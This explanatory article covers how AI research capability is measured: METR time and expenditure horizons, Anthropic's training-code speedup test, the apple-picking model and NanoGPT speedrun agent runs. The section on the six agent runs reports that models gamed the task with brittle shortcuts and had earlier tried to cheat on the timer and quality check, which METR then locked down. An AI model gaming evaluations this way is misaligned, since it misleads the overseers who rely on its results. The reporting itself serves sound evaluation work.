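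Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and METR has made the same point about its own tasks. The two sets of hours were also obtained differently. OpenAI's are estimates of how long the work would take, while METR's shorter tasks mostly have measured times.

### A faster program as a stand-in for hours

Developers also convert results from their own safety tests into human hours. Anthropic gives its models a piece of training code and scores them by how many times faster they make it run. A 4× speedup corresponds to four to eight hours of skilled work. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, reached about 3×, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× the following year.

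The 4× figure is easy to understand as a pass mark. A model that reaches it has done work that would take a skilled person most of a working day, and Claude Opus 4 fell a little short. The figure is much less useful for models far past it, because it is a single point and Anthropic gives no equivalent in hours for 52×.

Two simple ways of extending the conversion give very different answers. A score of 52× is 13 times the 4× pass mark, so if hours rise in proportion to the score, it corresponds to 52 to 104 hours of work. But improvements to a program tend to multiply. For example, two changes that each halve the running time make it four times as fast. A 4× speedup is two doublings and 52× is about 5.7, so if each doubling takes the same amount of work, 52× corresponds to only 11 to 23 hours.

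Both assumptions could be wrong. A programmer usually finds the easy improvements first, so the later doublings may take far longer than the early ones. Or one good idea that would take an expert an afternoon may account for most of the gain beyond 4×. The only way to know is to have experts work on the program until it runs 52 times as fast, and record how long they take.

The apparent size of an improvement also depends on how it is expressed. If the original program takes 100 seconds, a 3× improvement brings it down to about 33 seconds, a 4× improvement to 25, and a 52× improvement to about 2. Claude Opus 4 removed 67% of the running time, and Claude Mythos Preview removed 98%. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that a higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how many times better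 it is, because a small step in the score can be a huge step in ability, or the reverse.

METR's time horizon was 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an increase of at least ninefold. Between the same two models, the score on Anthropic's training-code task rose about 17-fold. Neither increase measures how much anyone's research sped up.

Treating 52× as a research speedup assumes that a laboratory's own training code is as easy to improve as the test program and that its researchers do nothing but wait for that code to finish. Laboratories have already spent years making their code fast, and further gains on such code can be tiny, like the 1.5% that Claude Opus 4.8 found on the NanoGPT speedrun.

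A direct test of people's time on similar work gives a far smaller number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to help. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The study was a pilot and compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but it measured the hours people spent, which a score of 52× doesn't.

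The test score is even less directly related to the pace of a whole laboratory. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic had accelerated to 1.9 times its rate before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### METR's November 2026 update

By late 2026, METR needed harder tasks and a way to test skills that a computer can't mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

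Some abilities were still growing exponentially, mainly in areas like coding, where a computer can check the answer. This is likely because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, which works well when success is quick to check. It's harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

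The models did much worse on two tests of judgment. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who do the same work, considered none of the designs useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation test is closer to AI research than most of the tasks in the earlier suite, because it includes deciding what to measure. It is also demanding, because METR's staff know what evaluations already exist and were looking for something they would use. Many designs by human researchers would presumably fail by that standard, but a model that could take over the work of METR's researchers would have to pass at least sometimes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has called for more open-ended tests, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results and welcomed the change of approach.

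Grading by human hours is also limited on these tasks, because the time horizon assumes that a person either finishes a task or doesn't. A researcher can spend forty hours on a new evaluation and produce nothing useful, or have the right idea in the first hour, so the time taken is a poor measure of how hard the task is to do well. When success depends on the quality of the result, testers need people to judge it, and the judges may disagree.

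According to METR's *研究*, the Chinese version of its list of research, the update also covers the cost of models over the whole life cycle of the work, along with their strengths, the limits of their judgment and the trend in their abilities. A time horizon does not account for cost, so an agent gets the same credit for a success whether the run cost a few dollars or several thousand.

Timing people costs more as tasks get longer, which is one reason that METR finds AI abilities harder to measure as they improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates this cost for the next range of tasks. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

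## Why agents lead early and fall behind later

On RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents were ahead in the first hours, but experts were ahead by the end. Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern with their apple-picking model, published in April 2026. They compare searching for ways to improve a program to picking apples from a tree. A robot clears the lower branches faster than a person can, but it can't reach the higher ones. Once the lower branches are bare, the robot adds nothing however long it runs, while the person, who can reach the whole tree, keeps picking.

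The apples stand for improvements, such as changes that make a training program run faster, and an apple's height stands for how hard it is to find. A low apple is one that the agent can find, so the model doesn't specify in advance which improvements are easy.

### The two curves

Let a score of 0 stand for the starting code and a score of 1 for every improvement there is to find. An expert finds a share $h$ of the remaining improvements per hour, so the amount that remains shrinks exponentially. After $t$ hours $e^{-ht}$ is left, and the expert's score is

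$$s_H(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}$$

If $h$ is 0.05, the expert finds about 5% of what is left in each hour, so progress slows as less remains but never stops.

The agent's curve needs two numbers. $L$ is the share of all improvements that are within its reach, and $a$ is the rate at which it finds those. Its score is

$$s_A(t) = L\,(1 - e^{-at})$$

The agent's score never exceeds $L$. At the start, the agent gains $aL$ per hour and the expert gains $h$, so the agent leads early if $aL$ is greater than $h$. If $L$ is below 1, the expert eventually overtakes the agent. Cunningham and Shetty write the same curves as functions of money spent instead of hours.

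In a hypothetical case with $h = 0.05$, $a = 1$ and $L = 0.4$, the agent works through the improvements within its reach twenty times as fast as the expert would, but those are only 40% of the total.

| Hours | Expert's score | Agent's score | Agent ÷ expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 10.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The time ratio at a score $s$ follows from solving each curve for $t$:

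$$\text{time ratio}(s) = \frac{a}{h} \cdot \frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1-s/L)}$$

| Score | Expert's hours | Agent's hours | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.39 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | never | none |

The time ratio never gets near 20, although $a$ is twenty times $h$. Even at the start it is only $aL/h = 8$, because the agent can find only 40% of the improvements that the expert can.

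Making the agent faster barely changes the crossover budget. The agent in this example has 99% of its final score after 4.6 hours, so the curves cross roughly when the expert reaches a score of $L$, which takes $-\ln(1-L)/h$ hours. An agent ten times as fast would still lose its lead after 10.2 hours. If the agent could find 60% of the improvements, the crossover would come at 18 hours, and if it could find 80%, at 32 hours. Halving the expert's speed would double the crossover budget. If the model is right, a longer crossover budget on the same task with the same experts means that agents can find harder improvements, but it is weak evidence about their speed.

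The expert's curve makes the expert look too fast at the beginning because it leaves out reading time. RE-Bench's experts would need two hours for reading, and adding that to each of the expert's times raises the time ratio from 7 to 14 at a score of 0.1, but only from 2.7 to 3.2 at a score of 0.39.

### When to switch from the agent to the expert

A researcher can use both. After $x$ hours of agent work and $y$ hours of expert work, the share of improvements still to find is

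$$e^{-hy}\left(L e^{-ax} + 1 - L\right)$$

The agent should run as long as its next hour finds more than the expert's next hour would. Leaving out the factor $e^{-hy}$, which affects both equally, the agent finds improvements at a rate of $aLe^{-ax}$ and the expert at a rate of $h(Le^{-ax} + 1 - L)$. The two are equal when

$$x = \frac{1}{a}\ln\!\left(\frac{L(a-h)}{(1-L)h}\right)$$

This gives a positive number of hours only if $aL$ is greater than $h$, which is also the condition for the agent to lead at the start. In the invented case, the fraction in brackets is 0.38/0.03, or about 12.7, and its logarithm is 2.5. The agent should work for about 2.5 hours, reaching a score of 0.37, and the expert should do the rest.

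An expert working alone needs 32.2 hours to reach a score of 0.8. After the agent has worked for 2.5 hours, the expert needs 23.0 more hours, so the agent has cut the expert's work by a factor of 1.4. If the expert does nothing while the agent runs, the whole job takes 25.5 hours and the factor is 1.26.

To reach a score of 0.99, the expert needs 92.1 hours alone and 82.9 after the agent has run. This saves 9.2 hours, the same as for the lower goal, but the speedup factor drops from 1.4 to 1.1. The saving doesn't depend on the goal because the agent always finds the same share of the remaining improvements, and the expert then finds 5% of what's left per hour. Yet the agent alone reaches a score of 0.3 five times as fast as the expert.

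The rule above treats an hour of agent time as costing the same as an hour of expert time. If the agent costs a tenth as much, the switch comes after 4.9 hours instead of 2.5. But this increases the expert's time savings only from 9.2 hours to 10.1, because few improvements within the agent's reach remain after the first 2.5 hours.

### Why two agents aren't worth two people

METR (2026) uses the apple-picking model to explain why spending $2,000 on agents may not give twice the gain of spending $1,000, even if an agent outperforms a person at $1,000. In its invented example, one agent scores 0.40 in eight hours and one expert scores 0.33. Adding more agents leaves the score at 0.40, because they find only what the first has already found. Two experts who share their findings score 0.55 with 16 hours of work between them.

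Earlier work by people doesn't have this effect. Suppose experts have already brought the program to a score of 0.8. The agent can add 40% of the remaining 0.2, or 0.08. This is less than the 0.4 it could add to untouched code, but the expert would also be slower, and would need the same 10.2 hours to add this 0.08 as to add the first 0.4. METR concludes more generally that an agent's performance relative to people depends on how much agent work has already gone into a problem, but not on how much human work has.

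A small gain on a heavily optimized program can therefore take an expert as much time as a large gain on a new one. Testers will also get a shorter crossover budget for the same agent if they start it from code that other agents have already improved.

Cunningham and Shetty give two rough estimates of how much expert work a single agent run was worth on well-studied problems in March 2026, one of about a week and the other of around a month. The lower one is close to the judgment of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they quote, who thought an agent had made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress on one task. Neither estimate can be multiplied by the number of agents.

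Agents also have trouble working together, which is a separate reason two of them fall short of two people. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. In the apple-picking model, two agents would reach no higher than one even with perfect teamwork.

### A new jump with each stronger model

A stronger model can find improvements that a weaker one can't. Suppose the agent with $L = 0.4$ has found everything it can, and its successor has $L = 0.6$. The new agent finds a third of the remaining improvements, which would have taken the expert about 8 hours. A third model with $L = 0.8$ finds half of what then remains, saving about 14 hours of expert work. Between releases, the expert works at the same rate as before.

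Cunningham and Shetty's model differs from the two standard ways of modeling AI's effect on research. In one, AI makes human researchers more productive, and in the other, computers do the work of researchers and can be run in larger numbers. Cunningham and Shetty point out that better AI makes research permanently faster in both. In their model, it brings a one-time gain, after which the laboratory returns to its old pace.

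Frequent jumps can be hard to tell from a permanent speedup. Suppose each release is worth ten hours of the expert's work. If releases come every forty working hours, the project advances by fifty hours of work in that time, which is 1.25 times the expert's pace alone. If they come every ten hours, it advances at twice that pace. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that AI had doubled the pace of research, but if the releases stopped, the pace would drop back to the expert's own.

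Cunningham and Shetty also expect real progress to be smoother than in their model, because developers keep improving the software around each AI model (the harness), human discoveries make further discoveries possible for agents, and researchers use AI in their own work.

The jumps could also feed on themselves if the improvements make the next model better. In a second version of the model, the agent's reach depends on all the improvements found so far. Progress then sustains itself without human work if

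$$f\beta > 1$$

where $f$ is how densely improvements lie just above the agent's current reach and $\beta$ is how much each further unit of improvement extends the next model's reach. With $f = 1$ and $\beta = 1.5$, an extra 0.1 of reach yields 0.1 of improvement, which extends the next model's reach by 0.15, and the steps keep growing. With $\beta = 0.5$, the steps are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and reach levels off. Cunningham and Shetty present this version as a proof of concept and give no estimates for either quantity.

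*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that acceleration can be temporary, which it calls a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps that each use 10 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, and a second tenfold improvement cuts it only to 10.1. A step can also have a natural limit. For example, if low-level code already reaches half the performance the chip can deliver, it can improve at most twofold. Unlike in the apple-picking model, progress here stalls even if the agent can find every remaining improvement to the step it works on.

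### How deep agents' improvements go

If agents have limited reach, most of their improvements should be easy ones. Results from several benchmarks that test how well agents speed up code fit this prediction. Cunningham and Shetty write that, in the reported results, agents find surface-level speedups but no new algorithms. One of the largest gains on a benchmark called AlgoTune, a 142-fold speedup, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematics library.

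In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model, using test runs of around five minutes each. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to train a model of GPT-2's quality by around 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, and he said they were real but not groundbreaking. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and he found the agent hesitant about open-ended ideas.

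The NanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison with people on the same program. With the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, METR (2026) graded the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 on a four-step scale:

- **Shallow**, such as changing one setting or upgrading a library.
- **Moderate**, which means adapting a known method in a way that takes expertise.
- **Deep**, which means a new idea or an unexpected use of one from another field.
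- **Breakthrough**, which means a new idea that others then adopt widely.

People have contributed at every level. Their best-known breakthrough is Muon, a method for updating a model during training. It cut the speedrun's time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. AI systems are credited in four records, all of which METR rated shallow or moderate.

METR warns against concluding from this that agents have shallower ideas than people. There are only four agent records, and they look much like recent records by people. Each credits a human co-contributor, and nobody has published how much direction the agents had or how many attempts failed. One of the four systems found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed.

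In METR's later experiment, which ran newer models on the speedrun, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for training other models. But the maintainer also praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the agent came up with after measuring which parts of the program took the most time.

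Shallow improvements can still be valuable. METR found that shallow and moderate records together made the speedrun about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a further factor of about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31-fold. An agent could not necessarily have found most of this speedup by itself, because many of the early records applied methods that researchers elsewhere had spent years developing.

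Agents have also beaten the best human solutions to some narrow problems. The TTT-Discover system made a GPU kernel used in protein-structure prediction more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the problem said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, but better executed. An agent that can find only the easier improvements could do this if people had missed some of them.

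How much agents can achieve also depends on the area of AI research. As a rough guess, Cunningham and Shetty expect less from agents in pretraining, the long first stage of training a large model, because checking whether a change works at full scale is expensive, and more in areas like prompting, where agents can cheaply try many variations. Cunningham and colleagues note similar unevenness in developers' own tests. On optimization problems, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they did poorly on complex debugging.

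### Other explanations for the plateau

An agent's score could also flatten because its mistakes build up, rather than because its reach is limited. Suppose an agent gains 0.4 an hour until a mistake sends it off course for good, and such mistakes happen at random, after one hour on average. Its expected score after $t$ hours is $0.4(1 - e^{-t})$, ignoring the one run in twelve that would reach the maximum. This is exactly the agent's curve in the invented case, so we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

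Testers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the first agent's last working version to a fresh copy of the same agent. The copy should make about as much progress as the first agent if mistakes caused the plateau, and add almost nothing if the first agent had run out of improvements it could find. RE-Bench's restarts can't distinguish them, because every attempt began from the original code. METR predicts from the apple-picking model that agents will gain less on code that agents have already improved, but it hasn't tested this directly.

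Limited memory is another possible cause. An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long job it may lose track of what it has tried. The AiScientist experiments support this explanation, since removing the agents' notes files hurt performance mostly in the later rounds. The explanation fits the apple-picking model if $L$ describes the whole agent, including its tools. Cunningham and Shetty say that agents that have stopped making progress need either stronger models or better harnesses.

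A third explanation is that agents have good ideas but choose badly among them. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes a test in which researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. Expert reviewers were impressed by some of the directions the agents proposed, but the agents quickly dropped them because of low-quality evidence.

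The apple-picking model assumes an agent either can find an improvement or can't, so it doesn't account for these agents, which had promising ideas and abandoned them. If poor judgment is the main problem, a researcher who spent a few minutes telling the agent which idea to pursue might get far more out of it than the model predicts. Two papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and optimization tasks with a clear score require less such judgment.

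METR's speedrun results also suggest that the limit on agents' reach isn't as sharp as the model assumes. With a fixed $L$, doubling the budget soon adds nothing. Older AI models did stop improving early, but newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. Some improvements may be within an agent's ability but take it a long time to find. The expert would still overtake the agent, but a longer run would be worth more than a fixed $L$ implies.

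### What the model leaves out

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge several simplifications. The most important for research speedup is that people and agents never work together. In practice, researchers use AI throughout the day, which could matter more than anything an agent finds alone. Suppose AI help makes the expert in the invented case 20% faster. For a goal of 0.99, that saves 15 of 92 hours, while the agent's solo run saves 9. For short projects, the solo run saves more. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents working alone to matter more in the long run, but say it isn't clear which matters more now.

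The model also leaves out the time and money that experiments take. Suppose the expert spends half of each hour waiting for training runs, and an agent has to wait just as long for the same runs. Even an agent that did everything else instantly would be only twice as fast at finding the improvements within its reach, so $a$ would be 0.1. Then $aL$ is 0.04, which is less than the expert's 0.05, and the agent never leads. An agent with more GPUs could run its experiments side by side, but its lead would then come from the extra computing power.

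How much this matters depends on the problem. On the speedrun, where a run takes under two minutes, one prolific contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing power. Experiments matter much more at large laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on final training runs. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, an earlier draft, argues that AI helps little if good ideas are scattered at random, since someone still has to test them one by one, but can help a great deal if they follow a pattern.

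The published replies focus on what the model implies about how AI will affect its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration, since agents' gains from optimizing algorithms may run out quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the model treats AI labor as abundant, although a laboratory has limited computing power to run its agents. If a new AI model can do more kinds of research task but needs no less computing power to run, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power across more tasks.

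Tadepalli's own model therefore includes both the share of research tasks that AI can do, which plays a similar role to $L$, and how much research AI produces per unit of computing power. Both must improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself, and extra progress on one can't make up for too little on the other. In Tadepalli's simulations, which accounted for uncertainty in the available data, acceleration occurred in 49% of runs, and output per unit of computing power was the tighter constraint in 80%. On this view, extending agents' reach may not be the hardest part of achieving acceleration.

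Diminishing returns from today's agents are also weak evidence about what would happen if $L$ reached 1. In the invented case, the crossover budget is 46 hours at $L = 0.9$ and 92 hours at $L = 0.99$. At $L = 1$ there is no crossover, and the agent is twenty times as fast as the expert at every score. Agents could therefore still be falling behind on long projects shortly before $L$ reaches 1.

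## Agents and people given the same money

So far the crossover budget has been a number of hours, but an agent and a person use different resources in an hour. In METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, each agent had 32 GPUs and could run experiments in parallel for up to five days, while the human contributors METR interviewed mostly worked on one GPU. A run that spends its full $10,000 allowance over five days costs about $83 an hour. In most runs, experiments took 70–90% of the money, which leaves $8 to $25 an hour for the language model, compared with the $150 at which METR prices a researcher's hour.

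A comparison in hours can also leave out the human work behind an agent's result. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent about ten weeks on research into neural network designs. It spent roughly 90% of that time waiting for GPUs or for training to finish. The project used around 2,400 GPU-hours, and a person watched over the agent for one to two hours a day while it was active. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost about $6,000. If the person did this on all fifty working days, the oversight would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour, more than the GPUs. A comparison in money includes these costs, which a laboratory needs to know when deciding whether to pay for agents or people.

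### Reading a horizon off two cost curves

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement. To find it, testers plot improvement against spending for agents and for people and see where the two curves cross. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below that amount and less on budgets above it.

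METR treats the human curve as a straight line, on which each 1% improvement costs a fixed amount $c$. If $G(x)$ is the agent's improvement after spending $x$ dollars, the expenditure horizon is the value of $x$ at which

$$G(x) = \frac{x}{c}$$

Suppose a person needs $2,500 for each 1% gain. An agent gains 1% with its first $1,000 but only another 0.2% with the next $2,000. After spending $3,000 each, the agent and the person have both gained 1.2%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000.

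A laboratory that spends $3,000 on this agent saves nothing, because a person would have cost the same. It saves the most, $1,500, by stopping at $1,000, when the agent has done work that would have cost $2,500 in wages. METR calls this $1,500 the cost saving, and thinks it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does. METR still prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

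Unlike METR's time horizon, the expenditure horizon takes account of cost and gives an agent credit for partial progress.

### What a 1% speedup costs in human labor

The speedrun's public history has 82 records from May 2024 to April 2026, each a new version of the training code that beat the previous best time. Nobody tracked the hours people spent on them, so METR estimated the hours in two ways.

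It interviewed two prolific contributors, who account for 25 of the records, and asked them about six in detail. They estimated that each of the six took between 5 and 40 hours. Together the six took 142 hours and made the program 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One record took about 25 hours for a gain of 0.7%, including 20 hours of exploring before the contributor found the idea. Another took 5 hours and gained 1.3% by changing one line of code.

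METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion for each record and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. On the six records with human estimates, the model's total was too low. For example, it estimated about 7 hours for a record that had taken 40, because the contributor had spent most of the time on reading and experiments that don't show in the final code. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of the human total to the model's. The corrected figure is about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The corrected total for all 82 records is roughly 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

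The correction is based on only six records, so it is imprecise. METR's 95% interval for it runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone means a 1% gain could cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900.

The estimates also leave out some work. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them, which he didn't assign to any record. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for a record itself. As METR pointed out in April, the public history shows only ideas that worked, so it excludes people who tried and never set a record. It also excludes researchers elsewhere who developed the methods that contributors borrowed. A borrowed method took about 2 hours per 1%, and an original one took about eight times as long.

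METR ignored the contributors' GPU costs, which matter less than the cost of their time. The two people it interviewed each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or around $300 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work. One agent run that used its full budget spent about as much on experiments as these two people spent on 25 records.

A straight line describes recent progress reasonably well, because a 1% gain cost about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This is surprising, since people usually find the easy improvements first. The contributors said that their tools and intuitions had improved while the remaining ideas became harder to find, and that the two effects had roughly canceled out. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. In the first 18 records or so, when contributors were mostly applying known methods,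 a 1% gain cost only about $200.

### Six agent runs

METR gave six models one run each, starting from record 78 of March 2026. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on the model and GPUs combined. Agents often declare themselves finished before trying very hard, so the software prompted them to keep going.

METR had first tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024, but some models already knew about later records. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named record 14. When METR asked the models about records after 78, none showed any knowledge of them. But the code at the later starting point already included at least one improvement made by an AI system, which probably left less for another agent to find.

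The agents' own scores overstated their progress. Training time varies between runs and between machines. A contributor who reran the 86.10-second record got 86.74 seconds, a difference of 0.7% with no change to the code. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep lucky ones. If an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect, and its timings vary with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of the 100 will look about 0.75% faster. METR therefore did at least 40 reruns of every solution for which an agent claimed progress.

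After these reruns, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had the longest horizon.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's work. So by METR's estimates, Opus 4.8 is the better buy when the budget would cover less than about three days of a researcher's time, and the researcher is the better buy when the budget is larger. METR finds the conversion to hours awkward because much of the agent's money went on experiments rather than anything like labor, but it is still useful for seeing the scale. The 22 hours are just over 1% of the 1,650 hours that people put into the speedrun, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had minimal effect on its progress.

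Each model had only one run, and METR's error bands reflect noise in timing but not variation in what an agent tries. A second run of Opus 4.8 might find different improvements, so its lead over GPT-5.5 may be due to chance.

Some of the remaining gains were real but not useful. Opus 4.8 got 0.55% by continuing to train past the planned end until the model happened to reach the target quality. GPT-5.5 got about 0.5% by freezing part of the network once the model was very close to the target. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both changes as brittle but considered some of the underlying techniques reasonable. METR regards such shortcuts as a form of cheating. It had already moved the timer and the quality check into files that agents couldn't edit, after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task.

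The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, but those ideas account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9%, which would take a person around 14 hours, and GPT-5.5 gained about 0.5%, which would take around 8 hours. Opus 4.8's best contribution was giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, which let the model reach the target about 60 steps earlier.

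### How the human estimate moves the horizon

Because the cost of human work is so uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher cost. The table also shows the agent's gain at each horizon, which is the horizon divided by the cost of 1%.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
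| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the human cost tenfold raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. Most of that increase comes from the first step, where a 2.5-fold rise in the human cost raises the horizon more than 27-fold.

The shape of the agent's curve explains this. Suppose that near the crossing the agent's gain grows as a power of its spending, $G(x) = kx^b$. Setting this equal to $x/c$ gives

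$$x = (kc)^{1/(1-b)}$$

If the agent has stopped improving, $b$ is 0 and the horizon rises in proportion to the human cost. If $b$ is 0.5, doubling the human cost quadruples the horizon. The closer $b$ is to 1, the closer the two curves are to parallel, so a small change in the slope of either one moves their crossing point a long way. The table implies that $b$ is about 0.7 for Opus 4.8 between $120 and $3,300, so the horizon grows with roughly the 3.6th power of the human cost. Between $3,300 and $14,400, $b$ is about 0.06, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to the human cost.

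The $14,400 figure is also less certain than the others. No run could spend more than $10,000, so the figure depends on an assumption about how Opus 4.8's curve would continue past that point.

METR argues the agent's gain is more stable than the horizon. This is true between the second and third rows, where Opus 4.8's gain hardly changes, but not between the first and second. METR also says the order of the models stays roughly the same, although GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 in the first row.

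The same table shows how much the horizon would rise if agents became cheaper. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and probably ran too many experiments. If a better set-up cut every cost to a quarter, Opus 4.8 would reach a gain of 1.44% for $3,600 instead of $14,400. A person would also need $3,600 for that gain, at $2,500 per 1%, so the horizon would rise only from $3,300 to $3,600. To raise it much further, an agent would have to find improvements that Opus 4.8 can't find with any budget.

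### Whether longer tasks make agents more expensive

The NanoGPT result is part of a wider dispute over what agents cost compared with people. Some critics of the time-horizon trend worry that agents are completing longer tasks partly by spending more, and that their cost is approaching human wages.

A chart that METR published with its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 gives some support to this. It plots the length of task an agent can do against the money spent running the model. People cost about $120 per hour at best. GPT-5 cost about $13 for each hour of human work it replaced on 45-minute tasks, and about $120 on two-hour tasks. The total therefore rose from roughly $10 to $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost around $350 per human hour at the limit of its ability. Across the few models on the chart, those with longer horizons also tended to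 cost more per human hour. If this continued, nobody would pay an agent to do tasks as long as the newest model's time horizon.

The chart probably overstates the cost, though. METR runs agents until they stop improving, which can cost many times what the result required, and some of the prices for OpenAI's models may have been overestimates. At their cheapest points, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per human hour.

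Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disagrees, estimating that an agent costs about 3% as much as a human on tasks at the agent's time horizon. The ratio depends on task length, which helps explain why estimates range from 3% to 100% or more. GPT-5 cost about a tenth as much as a person on 45-minute tasks and as much as a person on two-hour tasks.

At a 50% horizon, a user pays for two runs on average for each success, which raises the cost from 3% to 6%. The 6% leaves out the time someone spends finding out which run failed, and paying for more runs doesn't help on tasks that the agent fails every time.

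Neither view conflicts with the NanoGPT result. A time-horizon task ends when the agent solves it, so a successful run can cost a small fraction of a person's wages. The speedrun has no end point, because the time can always be reduced further. Testers keep raising the budget until the agent's gain is no larger than a person's would be for the same money, so at the expenditure horizon the agent costs 100% of what the person costs by definition. The chart also counts only the cost of running the model, while GPU experiments made up most of the spending on the speedrun.

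### Newer models

METR's runs didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted. Anthropic says Opus 5 needs an average of 26% fewer computing steps than its predecessor for similar performance. On METR's figures, a reduction of that size would hardly change the expenditure horizon, so it matters more whether newer models find improvements that Opus 4.8 missed.

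Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* suggests that they do. The company, which sells computing power, ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun about the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model being trained. Lower scores are better. The starting program scores 3,290 and the human record is 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% in 2.9 days, Opus 4.8 closed 39% in 3 days, and GPT-5.5 closed 8% in little more than a day.

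Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in the first 24 hours and took more than a week to close another 41 percentage points, so its returns diminished but it kept finding improvements. No model beat the human record. Prime Intellect doesn't report what the runs cost or how many hours went into the human record, so an expenditure horizon can't be calculated from the results.

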